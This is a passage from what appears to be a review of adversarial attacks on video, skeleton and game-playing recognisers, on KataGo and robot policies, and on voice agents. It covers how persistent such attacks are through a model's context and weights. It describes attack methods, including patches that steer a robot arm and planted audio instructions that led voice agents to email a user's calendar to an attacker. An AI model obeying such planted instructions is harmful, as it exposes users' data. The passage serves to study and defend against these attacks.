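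Li and colleagues tested the method on UCF-101, which contains YouTube videos of 101 actions, and on Jester, which contains videos of 27 hand gestures. The classifier normally labelled 96.1% of UCF-101 clips and 90.0% of Jester clips correctly. The patterns made it misclassify more than 80% of clips of the chosen action or gesture, while it still classified most other clips correctly. A simpler version, which added the same still pattern to every frame, worked on only some videos.

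The Jester result is direct evidence that an attacker can disrupt gesture recognition, but under conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker knew the classifier completely and altered the video on its way from the camera, by intercepting the stream or installing malware. The attack aimed only for a wrong label, so it could make a device miss a swipe, but Li and colleagues did not try to turn the swipe into a command of their choice. Some errors may have been small, because one of the gestures they attacked, sliding a hand to the right, closely resembles another in the collection, sliding two fingers to the right. Devices that sense gestures with radar, Wi-Fi signals or muscle sensors receive very different data, so a test on camera images is little guide to how they would respond.

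### Interfering with the camera or sensor

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes a perturbation that a lamp can produce. It shifts the colour of every pixel in a frame by the same amount and changes the shift from frame to frame, so the picture flickers. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker chooses only 270 numbers, one per frame for each of three colours. The search for these numbers penalises large shifts and abrupt changes between frames.

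In tests on video files, a pattern made for one particular video always caused an error in I3D, a classifier trained on 400 kinds of action, with an average shift of only 1% of the full brightness range. A single pattern for all videos caused errors in 93% of them but needed an average shift of 15.5%. When that pattern also had to work from any starting frame, the error rate fell to 83% and the shift rose to 18%. I3D had labelled all the test videos correctly before the patterns were added.

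Strong flicker can confuse a classifier even if nobody has designed it to. Pony and colleagues therefore compared their universal pattern with random flicker that jumped between the designed pattern's highest and lowest values:

| Largest permitted shift | Errors from designed flicker | Errors from random flicker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the brightness range | 26.2% | 12.2% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 23.6% |
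| 15% | 78.1% | 34.2% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 48.0% |

The design roughly doubled the error rate, but about half of the 93% would have occurred with meaningless flicker of the same strength.

For the physical test, the researchers put a colour-changing LED bulb in a room and controlled it over Wi-Fi while a person performed ordinary actions in front of a camera. In one version, they filmed the scene, then designed the flicker for it. While the person was ironing, the classifier's label changed to "drawing". The correct label returned shortly after the flicker stopped, once the affected frames had left the classifier's 90-frame buffer. In the other version, they used a pattern meant for any scene or action, and people in the room could see it.

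Altering the lighting is much closer to a real attack than editing a video file, since the altered light passed through a camera. But Pony and colleagues present the physical results only as examples, and their main paper gives no success rate for them. The attacker also needs to control the lighting and, for the less obvious version, know the scene in advance.

In WALNUT (2017), Trippel and colleagues showed that sound can make an accelerometer register motion that never happened. Accelerometers measure the movement of a tiny suspended mass, and sound at the right pitch can shake that mass while the device lies still. The hardware creates the false signal, as it does when ultrasound affects a microphone, so training the recogniser to resist adversarial examples would not address the cause.

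### Video-language models

By default, Gemini samples only one frame per second from a video, or one in thirty from an ordinary recording, so a pattern that depends on the order of consecutive frames would not reach it intact.

*FeatureFool* (2025) gets round this by adding the same perturbation to every frame, so it doesn't matter which ones the model loads. The method uses a neural network to extract the perturbation, a pattern of features, from a single frame, and needs no queries to the system under attack. Its success rate was above 70% on C3D and I3D, but both are classifiers that assign one label from a fixed list, so the figure doesn't measure how often the attack would change a video-language model's answer. The changes to the video were moderate, with an average (root-mean-square) error of at most 4% of the brightness range.

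*VidDoS* (2026) describes a further obstacle, which is that video-language models combine information from the frames they load, diluting faint noise spread across the picture before it reaches the part that writes the answer. The attack therefore mainly uses a patch that replaces one area of the picture, with a full-frame perturbation included only for comparison. It aims to keep the model writing when it should stop, which wastes computing time but doesn't make the model carry out an instruction. The patch is also likely to be easier to see than faint noise.

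### What a believable change to a skeleton must respect

An attacker can change far less in skeleton data than in video. A common format records the position of 25 joints in three dimensions, or 75 numbers per frame. A 60-frame movement contains 4,500 numbers, less than a hundredth as many as C3D's half-second clip. The numbers also depend on one another, because the distance between a wrist and its elbow is fixed.

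Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Adversarial Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Action Recognition*, turned these dependencies into limits on the altered movement:

- **Bone length.** |B′ − B| / B ≤ 0.01 to 0.03, where B is the distance between two connected joints and B′ is the same distance after the change.
- **Joint angle.** No angle changes by more than 0.1 to 0.2 radians, about 6 to 12 degrees.
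- **Speed.** |S′ − S| / S ≤ 0.1, where S is how far a joint travels from one frame to the next.

The search first finds a movement that fools the recogniser, usually one that breaks the limits badly. It then raises the penalty for each broken limit until the movement mostly complies. With full access to two recognisers, the search caused errors in 100% of movements from NTU, a large collection of depth-camera recordings. On average, bone lengths changed by 1.5% to 1.9% and joint angles by less than 6 degrees. In one example, a recogniser labelled a kick as "drinking water".

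For comparison, Zheng and colleagues ran a search that penalised only the total size of the change. The changes it found were smaller overall, but they altered bone lengths by 4% to 5% and joint angles by up to 14 degrees.

The limits become a serious obstacle when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. On skeletons from Kinetics, a collection with 400 kinds of action, the attack did not combine a high success rate with skeletons that kept to the stated limits on either of two recognisers. With a weak penalty, it produced the chosen label on a recogniser called HCN 90.2% of the time, but changed bone lengths by an average of 5.2%. With a penalty a hundred times stronger, bone lengths changed by only 1.4%, but success fell to 17.2%. On the other recogniser, success stayed above 98%, but bone lengths still changed by about 5%.

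SMART, the attack whose viewing tests the previous section described, treats believability as a cost to minimise instead of a fixed limit. Wang and colleagues look for the altered movement q̂ that minimises

0.4 · C + 0.6 · [0.7 · ‖b − b̂‖² + 0.3 · (0.6 · ‖q − q̂‖² + 0.4 · ‖a − â‖²)]

C measures how far the recogniser is from the wrong answer the attacker wants. The letters b, q and a stand for the original bone lengths, joint positions and accelerations, and the same letters with hats stand for the altered values. Wang and colleagues also tried matching velocity and higher rates of change, but found position and acceleration together gave most of the benefit. Smoothing the movement would have been easier, but it weakens energetic actions such as jumping.

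With full access to the recogniser, SMART produced any wrong label in about 97% to 99% of cases, averaged over five recognisers on each of three collections. When it had to produce a particular label, chosen at random, it succeeded in 72% to 90% of cases on average, with individual results from 40% to 100%. Some labels are much harder to produce than others because the two movements look less alike. For example, it is harder to get running labelled as squatting than to get clapping overhead labelled as raising both hands. The attack changed fast-moving joints the most, which suggests that the recognisers rely heavily on them.

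### Attacks that see only the answer

The skeleton attacks described so far use the recogniser's weights. Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *BASAR*, needed only the label that the recogniser returns. Their method starts from a different movement that already gets a wrong label and moves it gradually towards the original. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a small random step sideways, to avoid getting stuck.
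2. Move closer to the original, as long as the label stays wrong.
3. Correct the pose so that bone lengths and joint angles are possible for a human body.

BASAR succeeded in 100% of tests on three recognisers and three collections, for both arbitrary and chosen wrong labels. That figure is less impressive than it sounds. The search starts with a movement that already has the wrong label and never accepts one that loses it, so the success rate was bound to be high. It is more informative to ask how many of the final movements were physically plausible, meaning that every frame had possible bone lengths and joint angles:

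| Goal | Collection | ST-GCN | MS-G3D | SGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | HDM05 | 99.55% | 0.13% | 60.52% |
| Any wrong label | NTU | 4.68% | 0.86% | 28.95% |
| Chosen label | HDM05 | 56.98% | 1.64% | 20.96% |
| Chosen label | NTU | 0.63% | 0.00% | 2.63% |

The best result, on ST-GCN with clean motion-capture data from HDM05, is far from typical. Noise in the NTU recordings probably explains part of the drop on that dataset, since bones change length even in the original skeletons, but it can't explain why MS-G3D does so badly on the clean data. The plausible movements that fooled SGN also differed visibly from the originals, and Diao and colleagues think people would notice the difference if they saw the two side by side.

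The method also requires many queries. It allows up to 2,000 rounds for an NTU movement, or 3,000 when the attack aims for a chosen label, and each round checks the recogniser's answer several times. An attacker could do this with a private copy of the recogniser or through an open programming interface, but could hardly do it by walking past a security camera.

### Transfer between skeleton recognisers

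An attacker who can't make thousands of queries to the target recogniser has to design the movement on another one, and the success rate varies widely. SMART movements designed on a recogniser called 2s-AGCN fooled three others about 98% of the time but MS-G3D only 3% of the time. Attacks that Zheng and colleagues designed on one copy of HCN fooled a separately trained copy in 25% to 33% of cases and 2s-AGCN in 16% to 22%.

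In *TASAR*, Diao, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined the shape of the loss to find out why perturbations made for one skeleton recogniser often fail on another. When they made small changes to a recogniser's weights, the loss rose and fell much more sharply for models trained on skeletons than for one trained on images. A perturbation that depends on such a sharp dip in one model's loss is less likely to work on another model. Their attack therefore attaches many slightly different small networks to the known recogniser and searches for a perturbation that works on all of them. It also accounts for how each frame depends on the ones before it.

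TASAR caused errors in 35.5% of movements on recognisers not used to design the attack, averaged over several recognisers and two collections. SMART averaged about 12%, though it reached 98% in another study. Diao and colleagues used different source recognisers and capped every attack at the same small change, and either difference could explain the gap. A transfer rate for skeleton attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the source recogniser and the limit on the size of the change.

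Attacks aimed at a chosen label transferred much worse. On NTU, TASAR produced the intended label in 7% to 9% of cases, depending on the source recogniser. Random guessing among 60 actions would produce it about 2% of the time, so the attack does better than chance but is too unreliable for an attacker to depend on.

### Movements from a generative model

The June 2026 quality-preserving attack by Chang and colleagues achieves far higher rates. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into realistic movement. The search adds noise to both the original and the altered movement, then calculates how the diffusion model would clean up each one, given the correct label for the original and a randomly chosen wrong label for the altered version. It uses the difference between the two results to adjust the altered movement. The search uses the recogniser only to check whether its label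 has changed, and stops when it has.

The attack succeeded in 100% of cases on 100STYLE and NTU and 99.8% on HDM05, although every recogniser used randomized smoothing as a defence. It took 1.7 seconds per movement, compared with 18 seconds for a standard gradient attack. In a separate test on 100STYLE, the attacker had no access to the target recogniser during the search, but the attack still succeeded in 97.5% of cases, compared with 45.7% for TASAR.

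These rates are hard to interpret because the classes in 100STYLE are styles of movement rather than different actions, and the diffusion model pushes each movement towards another style. Some altered movements may have changed style, in which case the recogniser's new label was correct. Wang and colleagues checked for this by asking viewers which label fitted each altered movement. Chang and colleagues asked volunteers only which movements looked altered, so a convincing change of style would have passed their test.

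The rates for the older attacks are also odd. SMART succeeded 34% of the time with full access and 42% without it, although more access should help. Differences between the two procedures, or errors from the smoothing itself, may account for part of these percentages. Neither would account for the whole gap between 97.5% and 45.7%, but another team would need to test the attack on distinct actions before the result could count as evidence that a stranger can disguise a kick from an AI system.

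### Defences for skeleton recognisers

Zheng and colleagues proposed a form of randomized smoothing that uses 50 noisy copies of a movement and evens out each copy over neighbouring frames. The extra step helps because real bodies move little between frames. Against attacks designed without regard to the defence, it raised recognisers' accuracy from 0% to between 40% and 79%, depending on the model, data and type of attack. Their normal accuracy was between 86% and 95%.

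They also calculated guarantees by the method of Cohen and colleagues. For HCN, about half of the test movements were guaranteed to keep their correct label under any change up to size 0.5, but accuracy on unaltered movements fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Their own attacks for an arbitrary wrong label averaged about 0.3 in size on the ordinary version of HCN. The guarantee therefore covers changes as large as those in real attacks, unlike the guarantees for speech. It does not cover larger changes, including the natural-looking ones from Chang and colleagues, whose attack defeated smoothing almost completely.

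Adversarial training worked well against transferred attacks. TASAR fooled recognisers trained this way in at most 20% of cases. Against BEAT, a defence that combines the answers of many slightly different models, it still succeeded on unfamiliar recognisers in 20% to 60% of cases. These tests didn't measure how well adversarial training works against an attacker who prepared for it.

Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs, but skeleton-based recognisers may be able to avoid this loss. *Understanding the Vulnerability of Skeleton-based Human Activity Recognition via Black-box Attack* (2022), a longer study of BASAR, reports a form of training that generally improved both accuracy and robustness. Input features may also improve robustness. BASAR needed larger changes to fool SGN, which receives the type of each joint as well as its position, than to fool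 the other recognisers it attacked.

### Whether a person could perform the altered movement

In the studies by Zheng, Diao, Chang and their respective colleagues, a computer altered the movements and passed them to the recogniser as data. Nobody performed the altered movements in front of a camera. Zheng and colleagues still call theirs "reproducible", Diao and colleagues call the plausible ones from BASAR "implementable", and Chang and colleagues write that people could physically perform theirs. The longer BASAR study is more careful, saying that people could "theoretically" perform the movements and that an attack on a real system would depend on how the system is set up. In the lamp experiment by Pony and colleagues, a person did appear before a live camera but moved normally, and the light caused the error.

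The three claims rest on different checks, and none is enough to show that a person could perform the movement. BASAR counts a movement as plausible if every frame has possible bone lengths and joint angles, but a person who could hold each pose might still fall over when moving through them all at the required speed. Zheng and colleagues limit speed as well, but only relative to the original movement. Chang and colleagues measure smoothness, which rules out trembling joints but doesn't test balance or strength.

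Even a movement within human ability would have to be precise. The average change of almost 6 degrees that Zheng and colleagues report for HCN would move the end of a 30 cm forearm by about 3 cm. A dancer could learn one such adjustment, but the attack specifies a different one for every joint in every frame, and a performer would have to make them all together in the middle of a kick. The attack also requires a 2% change in bone length, or 6 mm for a 30 cm forearm, which no performer could produce. Such a change could appear in the data only through an error in the pose-estimation software.

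Zheng and colleagues note that skeleton data is usually noisy and regard deviations of under 10 degrees as ordinary. This helps the attacker avoid detection, because the altered movement is hard to distinguish from a normal tracking error. But the tracker will also add its own errors to the performance, perhaps as large as the intended change, and the attacker can't control them. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much people vary when they repeat an action, so their results don't show whether human imprecision or tracking error would be the greater problem.

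Their defence gives a rough idea of what would happen. Adding noise and smoothing the result often restored the correct label, so many of these altered movements stop working after small random changes. Human variation differs from computer noise because an arm that starts too high tends to stay too high for several frames, which smoothing won't remove. The movements from Chang and colleagues still worked with added noise, so they would be better candidates for a live test.

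An attacker could also search for a movement that works across many imperfect performances and tracking errors, much as Athalye and colleagues designed their turtle to work from different viewpoints. That movement would probably have to differ more from the original, so an onlooker might notice something wrong with the kick.

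## Experiments on agents that act over time

When a recogniser mislabels a kick, the mistake doesn't affect how it labels the next clip. An agent's action, by contrast, changes what the agent observes next. The agent's policy is the learned rule that picks each action from the latest observation. For example, a policy that plays the video game Pong moves the paddle, receives a new screen and chooses the next move.

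This feedback can correct an error or let it grow. Suppose an attack pushes a robot's hand 1 mm off course at every step. If the robot corrects half of its total error at each step, the hand never strays more than 2 mm. If it corrects nothing, the hand is 40 mm off after 40 steps. Some errors, such as dropping a glass and breaking it, can't be undone by later actions.

Success is also harder to define. An image has a correct label, but at many moments in a game the choice of action doesn't matter. Researchers therefore measure how much reward (usually the score) the agent loses over a whole game, or whether it completes its task.

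### Small changes to game screens

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method, described earlier for images, to programs that play four Atari games. These programs, called policies, were trained by reinforcement learning, which means they improved by trial and error to earn more reward. Each policy received the last four screens as 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. In many cases, changing each value by 0.001 cut the score by half or more.

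Nobody could see such a change. Ordinary image files store only 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the altered screen in one would erase the perturbation. The experiment is also a poor guide to what an outsider could do, because the researchers changed the numbers after the program had processed the screen, rather than changing the picture on a display.

For the same total change, altering a few pixels by a large amount harmed the policy's performance the most. In Pong, the attack added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. A spectator might well notice the fake ball.

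The attacks also transferred between policies trained for the same game. They did less harm when the attacker's policy had started from different random weights, and even less when it had learned by a different method, but they still lowered the score considerably in most games. The only goal of all these attacks was to make the agent play badly.

### Choosing the moment and the destination

Altering every screen is wasteful when the ball is far from the paddle and no action matters. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore measured how much the agent's choice matters at each moment:

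c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy assigns to action a on screen s. The difference is large when the policy assigns one action a much higher probability than the others, for example when the ball is about to pass the paddle. The attacker alters the screen only at those moments, searching for a small perturbation that makes the agent take the action that had the lowest probability. Across five Atari games, altering an average of 25% of the screens reduced the score as much as altering all of them.

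Lin and colleagues also tried to lead the agent to a chosen situation, which they called an enchanting attack. It repeats four steps:

1. A model trained to predict video estimates which screen would follow from each of 2,000 possible sequences of actions.
2. A planner refines the best sequences and picks the one that should end closest to the target screen.
3. The attacker perturbs the current screen so that the agent takes the first action in the plan.
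4. The game produces a new screen, and the attacker plans again from there.

For targets less than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It succeeded less often in the other two, Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted less accurately.

These rates are possible because the attacker plans again after every step. If an attacker had to force 40 fixed actions in a row and each attempt worked 95% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed only 13% of the time. An attacker who sees the result of each action can instead work around a failure.

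The targets were fairly easy, however. Lin and colleagues created each one by playing random actions from the same starting point, so the agent could always reach it. They did not choose targets for the harm they would do. A trial counted as a success if the final screen was close enough to the target overall, a measure that gives little weight to small objects such as a ball. The attacker also needed the policy's weights and the ability to alter its input at every step.

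Later researchers also train the attacker. In some methods, a second policy learns over many games which perturbations harm the agent most in the long run. The results depend heavily on how the attacker is tuned. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents against 432 versions of one such attacker, and which versions ranked in the strongest 5% differed greatly from one defence to another. A fair test therefore requires tuning the attacker against each defence, as it does for speech.

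### Opponents that win by moving oddly

A stranger usually can't edit an agent's observations, but can walk into its view. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an opponent's movements alone could mislead a policy.

Gleave and colleagues used four contests between simulated robots. In one, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Each robot receives exact numbers for the state of its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints. Another team had trained the victim policies for at least 680 million steps against older versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim's weights fixed and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, rewarding the opponent only for winning. This training used the victim's actions but not its weights.

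The new blocker never learned to block. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues repeated the contest with a "masked" runner, which always received the same typical starting position for its opponent instead of the real one. These are the blockers' win rates:

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
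|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | At most 1% |

Seeing the blocker helps the runner against an ordinary opponent, but the runner does much better against the adversarial blocker when that blocker's position is hidden. Hiding the position would not have helped if the adversarial blocker had been winning by getting in the way. Strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner either, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of the time. In a penalty shoot-out, random and limp opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so the adversary's wins there are weaker evidence of misdirection.

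In sumo wrestling, the opponent loses if it falls, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. The kneeling opponent won 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents won.

A spectator would see at once that the blocker was behaving strangely, although they might take it for a fault. The experiment therefore shows that visible behaviour can steer an agent, but not that imperceptible input can. The victim also received perfect measurements of its opponent's joints, whereas a real robot would have to estimate them from a camera. Nobody tested whether a person could perform the movements.

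Gleave and colleagues suspected that an opponent does more harm when it controls more of what the victim observes. The attack was much weaker in a version of sumo with four-legged robots, where the victim observes the opponent's position as 15 numbers instead of 24. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and Soh (2022) found that another agent's actions could mislead policies even in simple settings where observations consist of few numbers and information is complete. They consider the problem particularly relevant to robots that work among people.

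Retraining helped the runner against the adversary it had practised against, but not against new ones. After the runner practised against the adversarial blocker, that blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner lost its skill against an ordinary blocker. A runner that practised against both kept more of its skill, though the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first. But the new blockers lay down and tripped the runner, so retraining may have removed the original confusion and left a more ordinary weakness to being tripped.

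### A superhuman program that loses at Go

The simulated runners were not especially capable, which might explain why they were easy to mislead. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tried the same approach on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Players take turns placing stones and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

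The attacker could run the Go program KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary, a program that played against KataGo, had to follow the rules of Go. The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This adversary won 99.9% of games. After the researchers changed KataGo to prevent such passes, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

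The researchers then trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training took. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the move just before it.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
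| 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The extra rule about passing applied to KataGo in the first two rows of the table but not in the last two. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but at ten million visits each move takes over an hour on expensive home equipment. The adversary is not a strong player, since it loses to human amateurs, and it beats KataGo only by exploiting this one misjudgement.

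People can exploit this weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. The same player won even after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. The comparison is rough because the versions and time limits differed, but knowing the weakness evidently gave a much larger advantage than being the world's best player.

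The attack also worked better against other programs when people used it. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have used the strategy to beat both of these and two other programs, probably because a person who understands it can adapt when the opponent plays an unexpected move.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

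In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, losing all 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the developer's own method, which by then had run for much longer. In the second, they alternated between training a new adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different design, because the developer had suggested that the old design judged groups of stones too locally. Fresh attacks had these win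 rates:

| Defended program | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
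| Nine rounds of training | Adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Nearly all the other attacks were variations on the ring attack. People find these variations about equally easy to answer, but training KataGo against one did not protect it against the next. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer also described the attacks on the transformer and on the program trained over nine rounds as ring attacks.

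The defences did make attacks harder. The same summary, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the *Beyond the Board* version of the December 2023 ring attack won 65% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, but only 27% when it used 65,536. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it attacked. But even a partly trained version, which won over 60% of games at 256 visits, took about 500 days on a single graphics processor. Finding a new weakness therefore takes a lot of computing for an individual, though copying a known one may take none.

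The results here don't show whether the attack works on the networks of late 2026, because the newest network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. The release notes for the program up to KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) list no fix, but continued training of the network could provide one without any change to the program. The same release adds experimental support for training transformers, which is unlikely to solve the problem by itself, since the earlier transformer did not solve it.

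Agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter have the same problem as Go agents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained new opponents against fixed Street Fighter agents and concluded that current methods for competitive games do not easily produce agents that a dedicated opponent can't exploit.

### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and outputs the movements of a robot. Most of the recent attacks on these models place something in front of the camera. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed patch in the workspace of a real robot arm controlled by OpenVLA, a public model. The patch reduced the arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials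 for each figure.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, designed the surface of a sphere to disrupt two other models, Pi0 and RDT. In simulated and real tests, the sphere reduced average task success by 31.2% to 39.9%, and success fell almost to zero in complex scenes. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, made patches without knowing the design of the model or the robot arm. The patches disrupted the match between the model's internal representations of the image and the instruction, and greatly increased failures in simulation. They also proposed a defence that removed much of the damage.

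These robots also fail without an attack, and any unfamiliar object can distract them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) measured both effects with OpenVLA on a standard set of simulated tasks. The robot failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary one. It failed every time with patches designed using full access to the model. With patches designed without that access, it failed 86.0% of the time in the simulated-patch setting and 79.3% in the physical-patch setting. An earlier method that also lacked access had failure rates of 42.3% and 39.3%, about the same as with an ordinary patch.

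In the same study, the researchers also tried to make the robot take an action they had chosen, as well as fail at its task. While a real robot arm was placing a slice of bread in a basket, they put a printed patch in the camera's view. The arm moved to the position they had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its task when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. This is direct evidence that an object can steer a real robot, and that the effect lasts only while the object is in view. However, the patch only made the robot repeat a single action for as long as it was present.

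*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) describes a patch that disrupts how a robot handles whichever object the patch is placed beside. The attacker can choose which object the robot mishandles, but doesn't choose what the robot does instead.

People can see all these patches and spheres, even if they don't suspect them. A faint change to every pixel is a different attack, because the attacker would normally have to alter the images between the camera and the model. *AttackVLA* (2025), a set of tests on simulated tasks and a real arm, includes patches, backdoors and projected gradient descent, the usual way to compute such faint changes. A printed patch's success on a real arm is little evidence that a faint perturbation would work there, since the patch can use stronger colours and sharper edges.

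### Sound and gesture as ways in

None of these robot tests delivers the attack through sound or a human gesture. *One Patch, Many Policies* mentions earlier attacks through language, images and backdoors. Other researchers may have tried sound or gesture, but the closest evidence here comes from Gleave and colleagues' simulated opponents and Lim and Soh's visible agents, whose actions mislead a policy that observes them.

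A robot that takes spoken instructions has a more obvious weak point in its speech recogniser. If the recogniser turns sound into text for the robot's model, any attack that makes it write a chosen command could also give the robot a new instruction. The earlier experiments on recognisers suggest how such an attack might begin, but they don't show that a robot would carry out the command. The robot might be unable to perform the task or might ask for confirmation.

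### Setting a whole sequence of actions

As with transcripts, making an agent fail in some way is much easier than making it do what the attacker chooses. To control a sequence of actions, the attacker has to induce the right action at each step while the agent's situation keeps changing.

A printed patch is badly suited to guiding a robot arm through several different movements, because it stays the same whatever the robot does. An attacker would probably need to change the pattern as the arm moved, for example on a screen, and to see how the arm responded. The enchanting attack had that kind of feedback, and it is the clearest demonstration here of leading an agent to an arbitrary situation. But it required access to the agent's weights, control of every frame the agent saw, and a game predictable enough for the attacker to plan ahead.

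Changing the agent's goal may be a more practical way to make it perform a long sequence of actions. An agent that accepts a false instruction uses its own skill to carry it out and corrects its mistakes along the way. Voice agents carried out such an instruction in two steps when they listed a user's calendar entries and emailed them to an attacker.

The ring attack on KataGo shows a third way to steer an agent, through moves in the game rather than false instructions or altered input. The expert player could not dictate KataGo's individual moves, but could respond to each one and repeatedly bring about the same kind of blunder. This is the most reliable steering over a long sequence in any of these experiments, and every move that produced it was visible on the board.

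## Whether the effect lasts beyond one response

KataGo kept losing to the ring attack because its weights did not change between games. Fixed weights also limit what an attacker can achieve with a manipulated sound.

### What fixed weights rule out

A response from a deployed model depends on two things:

response = f(θ, c)

Here θ stands for the weights and c for everything the model receives at that moment, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any saved notes and the new request. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same θ and c give the same probabilities but not always the same words. Suppose somebody plays a manipulated recording on Monday. If c contains no trace of it on Tuesday and θ has not changed, Tuesday's probabilities are the same as they would have been without the recording.

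The effect can therefore outlast one response only if the attack changes the context c or the model's parameters θ. The recording, or the model's reply to it, can stay in c for the rest of a conversation. Either can return in later conversations if the system saves notes and rereads them. The attack can change θ only if a developer later trains the model on data that the attacker has influenced.

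More can enter c than the argument suggests. *Position: Stateless Yet Not Forgetful* (2026) points out that a model's earlier output often becomes input again through ordinary work. A programmer might generate code with an assistant and ask for changes to it days later, in a new session. A company might paraphrase a chatbot's reply in a follow-up support ticket. In both cases, an instruction that a hijacked model wrote into the code or the reply could reach a later session without any memory feature. An agent's actions can have the same effect, since the agent may read on Tuesday a calendar entry it created on Monday.

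### Systems that learn while in use

The argument also assumes that θ stays fixed between training runs. A system that adjusts itself after each input doesn't meet this condition, and a sound could then have a lasting effect without any saved notes. Suppose a voice check stores a profile p, a list of numbers that describes the owner's voice. After accepting a recording with the description e, it updates the profile:

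new p = 0.95 · p + 0.05 · e

Each accepted recording moves the voice profile 5% of the remaining distance towards that recording. Twenty accepted recordings of the same altered voice would move it 64% of the way (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the check might then accept the attacker's unaltered voice too. Twenty genuine recordings from the owner would then undo most of the change, leaving the profile 23% of the way towards the altered voice.

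The numbers are only an illustration, and the attacker would have to pass the check before the profile began to change. Still, an attack on a system like this could have a lasting effect even if the weights are fixed. Developers of large language models, by contrast, usually collect data, filter it and train a new version later, which gives them a chance to remove a suspicious recording before it affects θ.

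### Later turns of the same conversation

Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study, published by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2023, in which planted instructions influenced later dialogue. The sound had to work only once, because the model's reply then became part of the conversation. Deleting the audio file afterwards would not help if the reply remained.

The 2023 study consisted of a few demonstrations, so it doesn't measure how often the effect survives a given number of turns. AudioHijack's success rates don't measure duration either. Some planted content seems to fade quickly, as when VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni corrected a false fact they had just repeated. A persona might last longer than a false fact, because nothing the model learned in training conflicts with talking like a pirate, and every reply in that style gives it another example to continue.

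The effect ends when the user starts a new conversation, or when the system drops the older turns to make room for new ones.

### Saved memories

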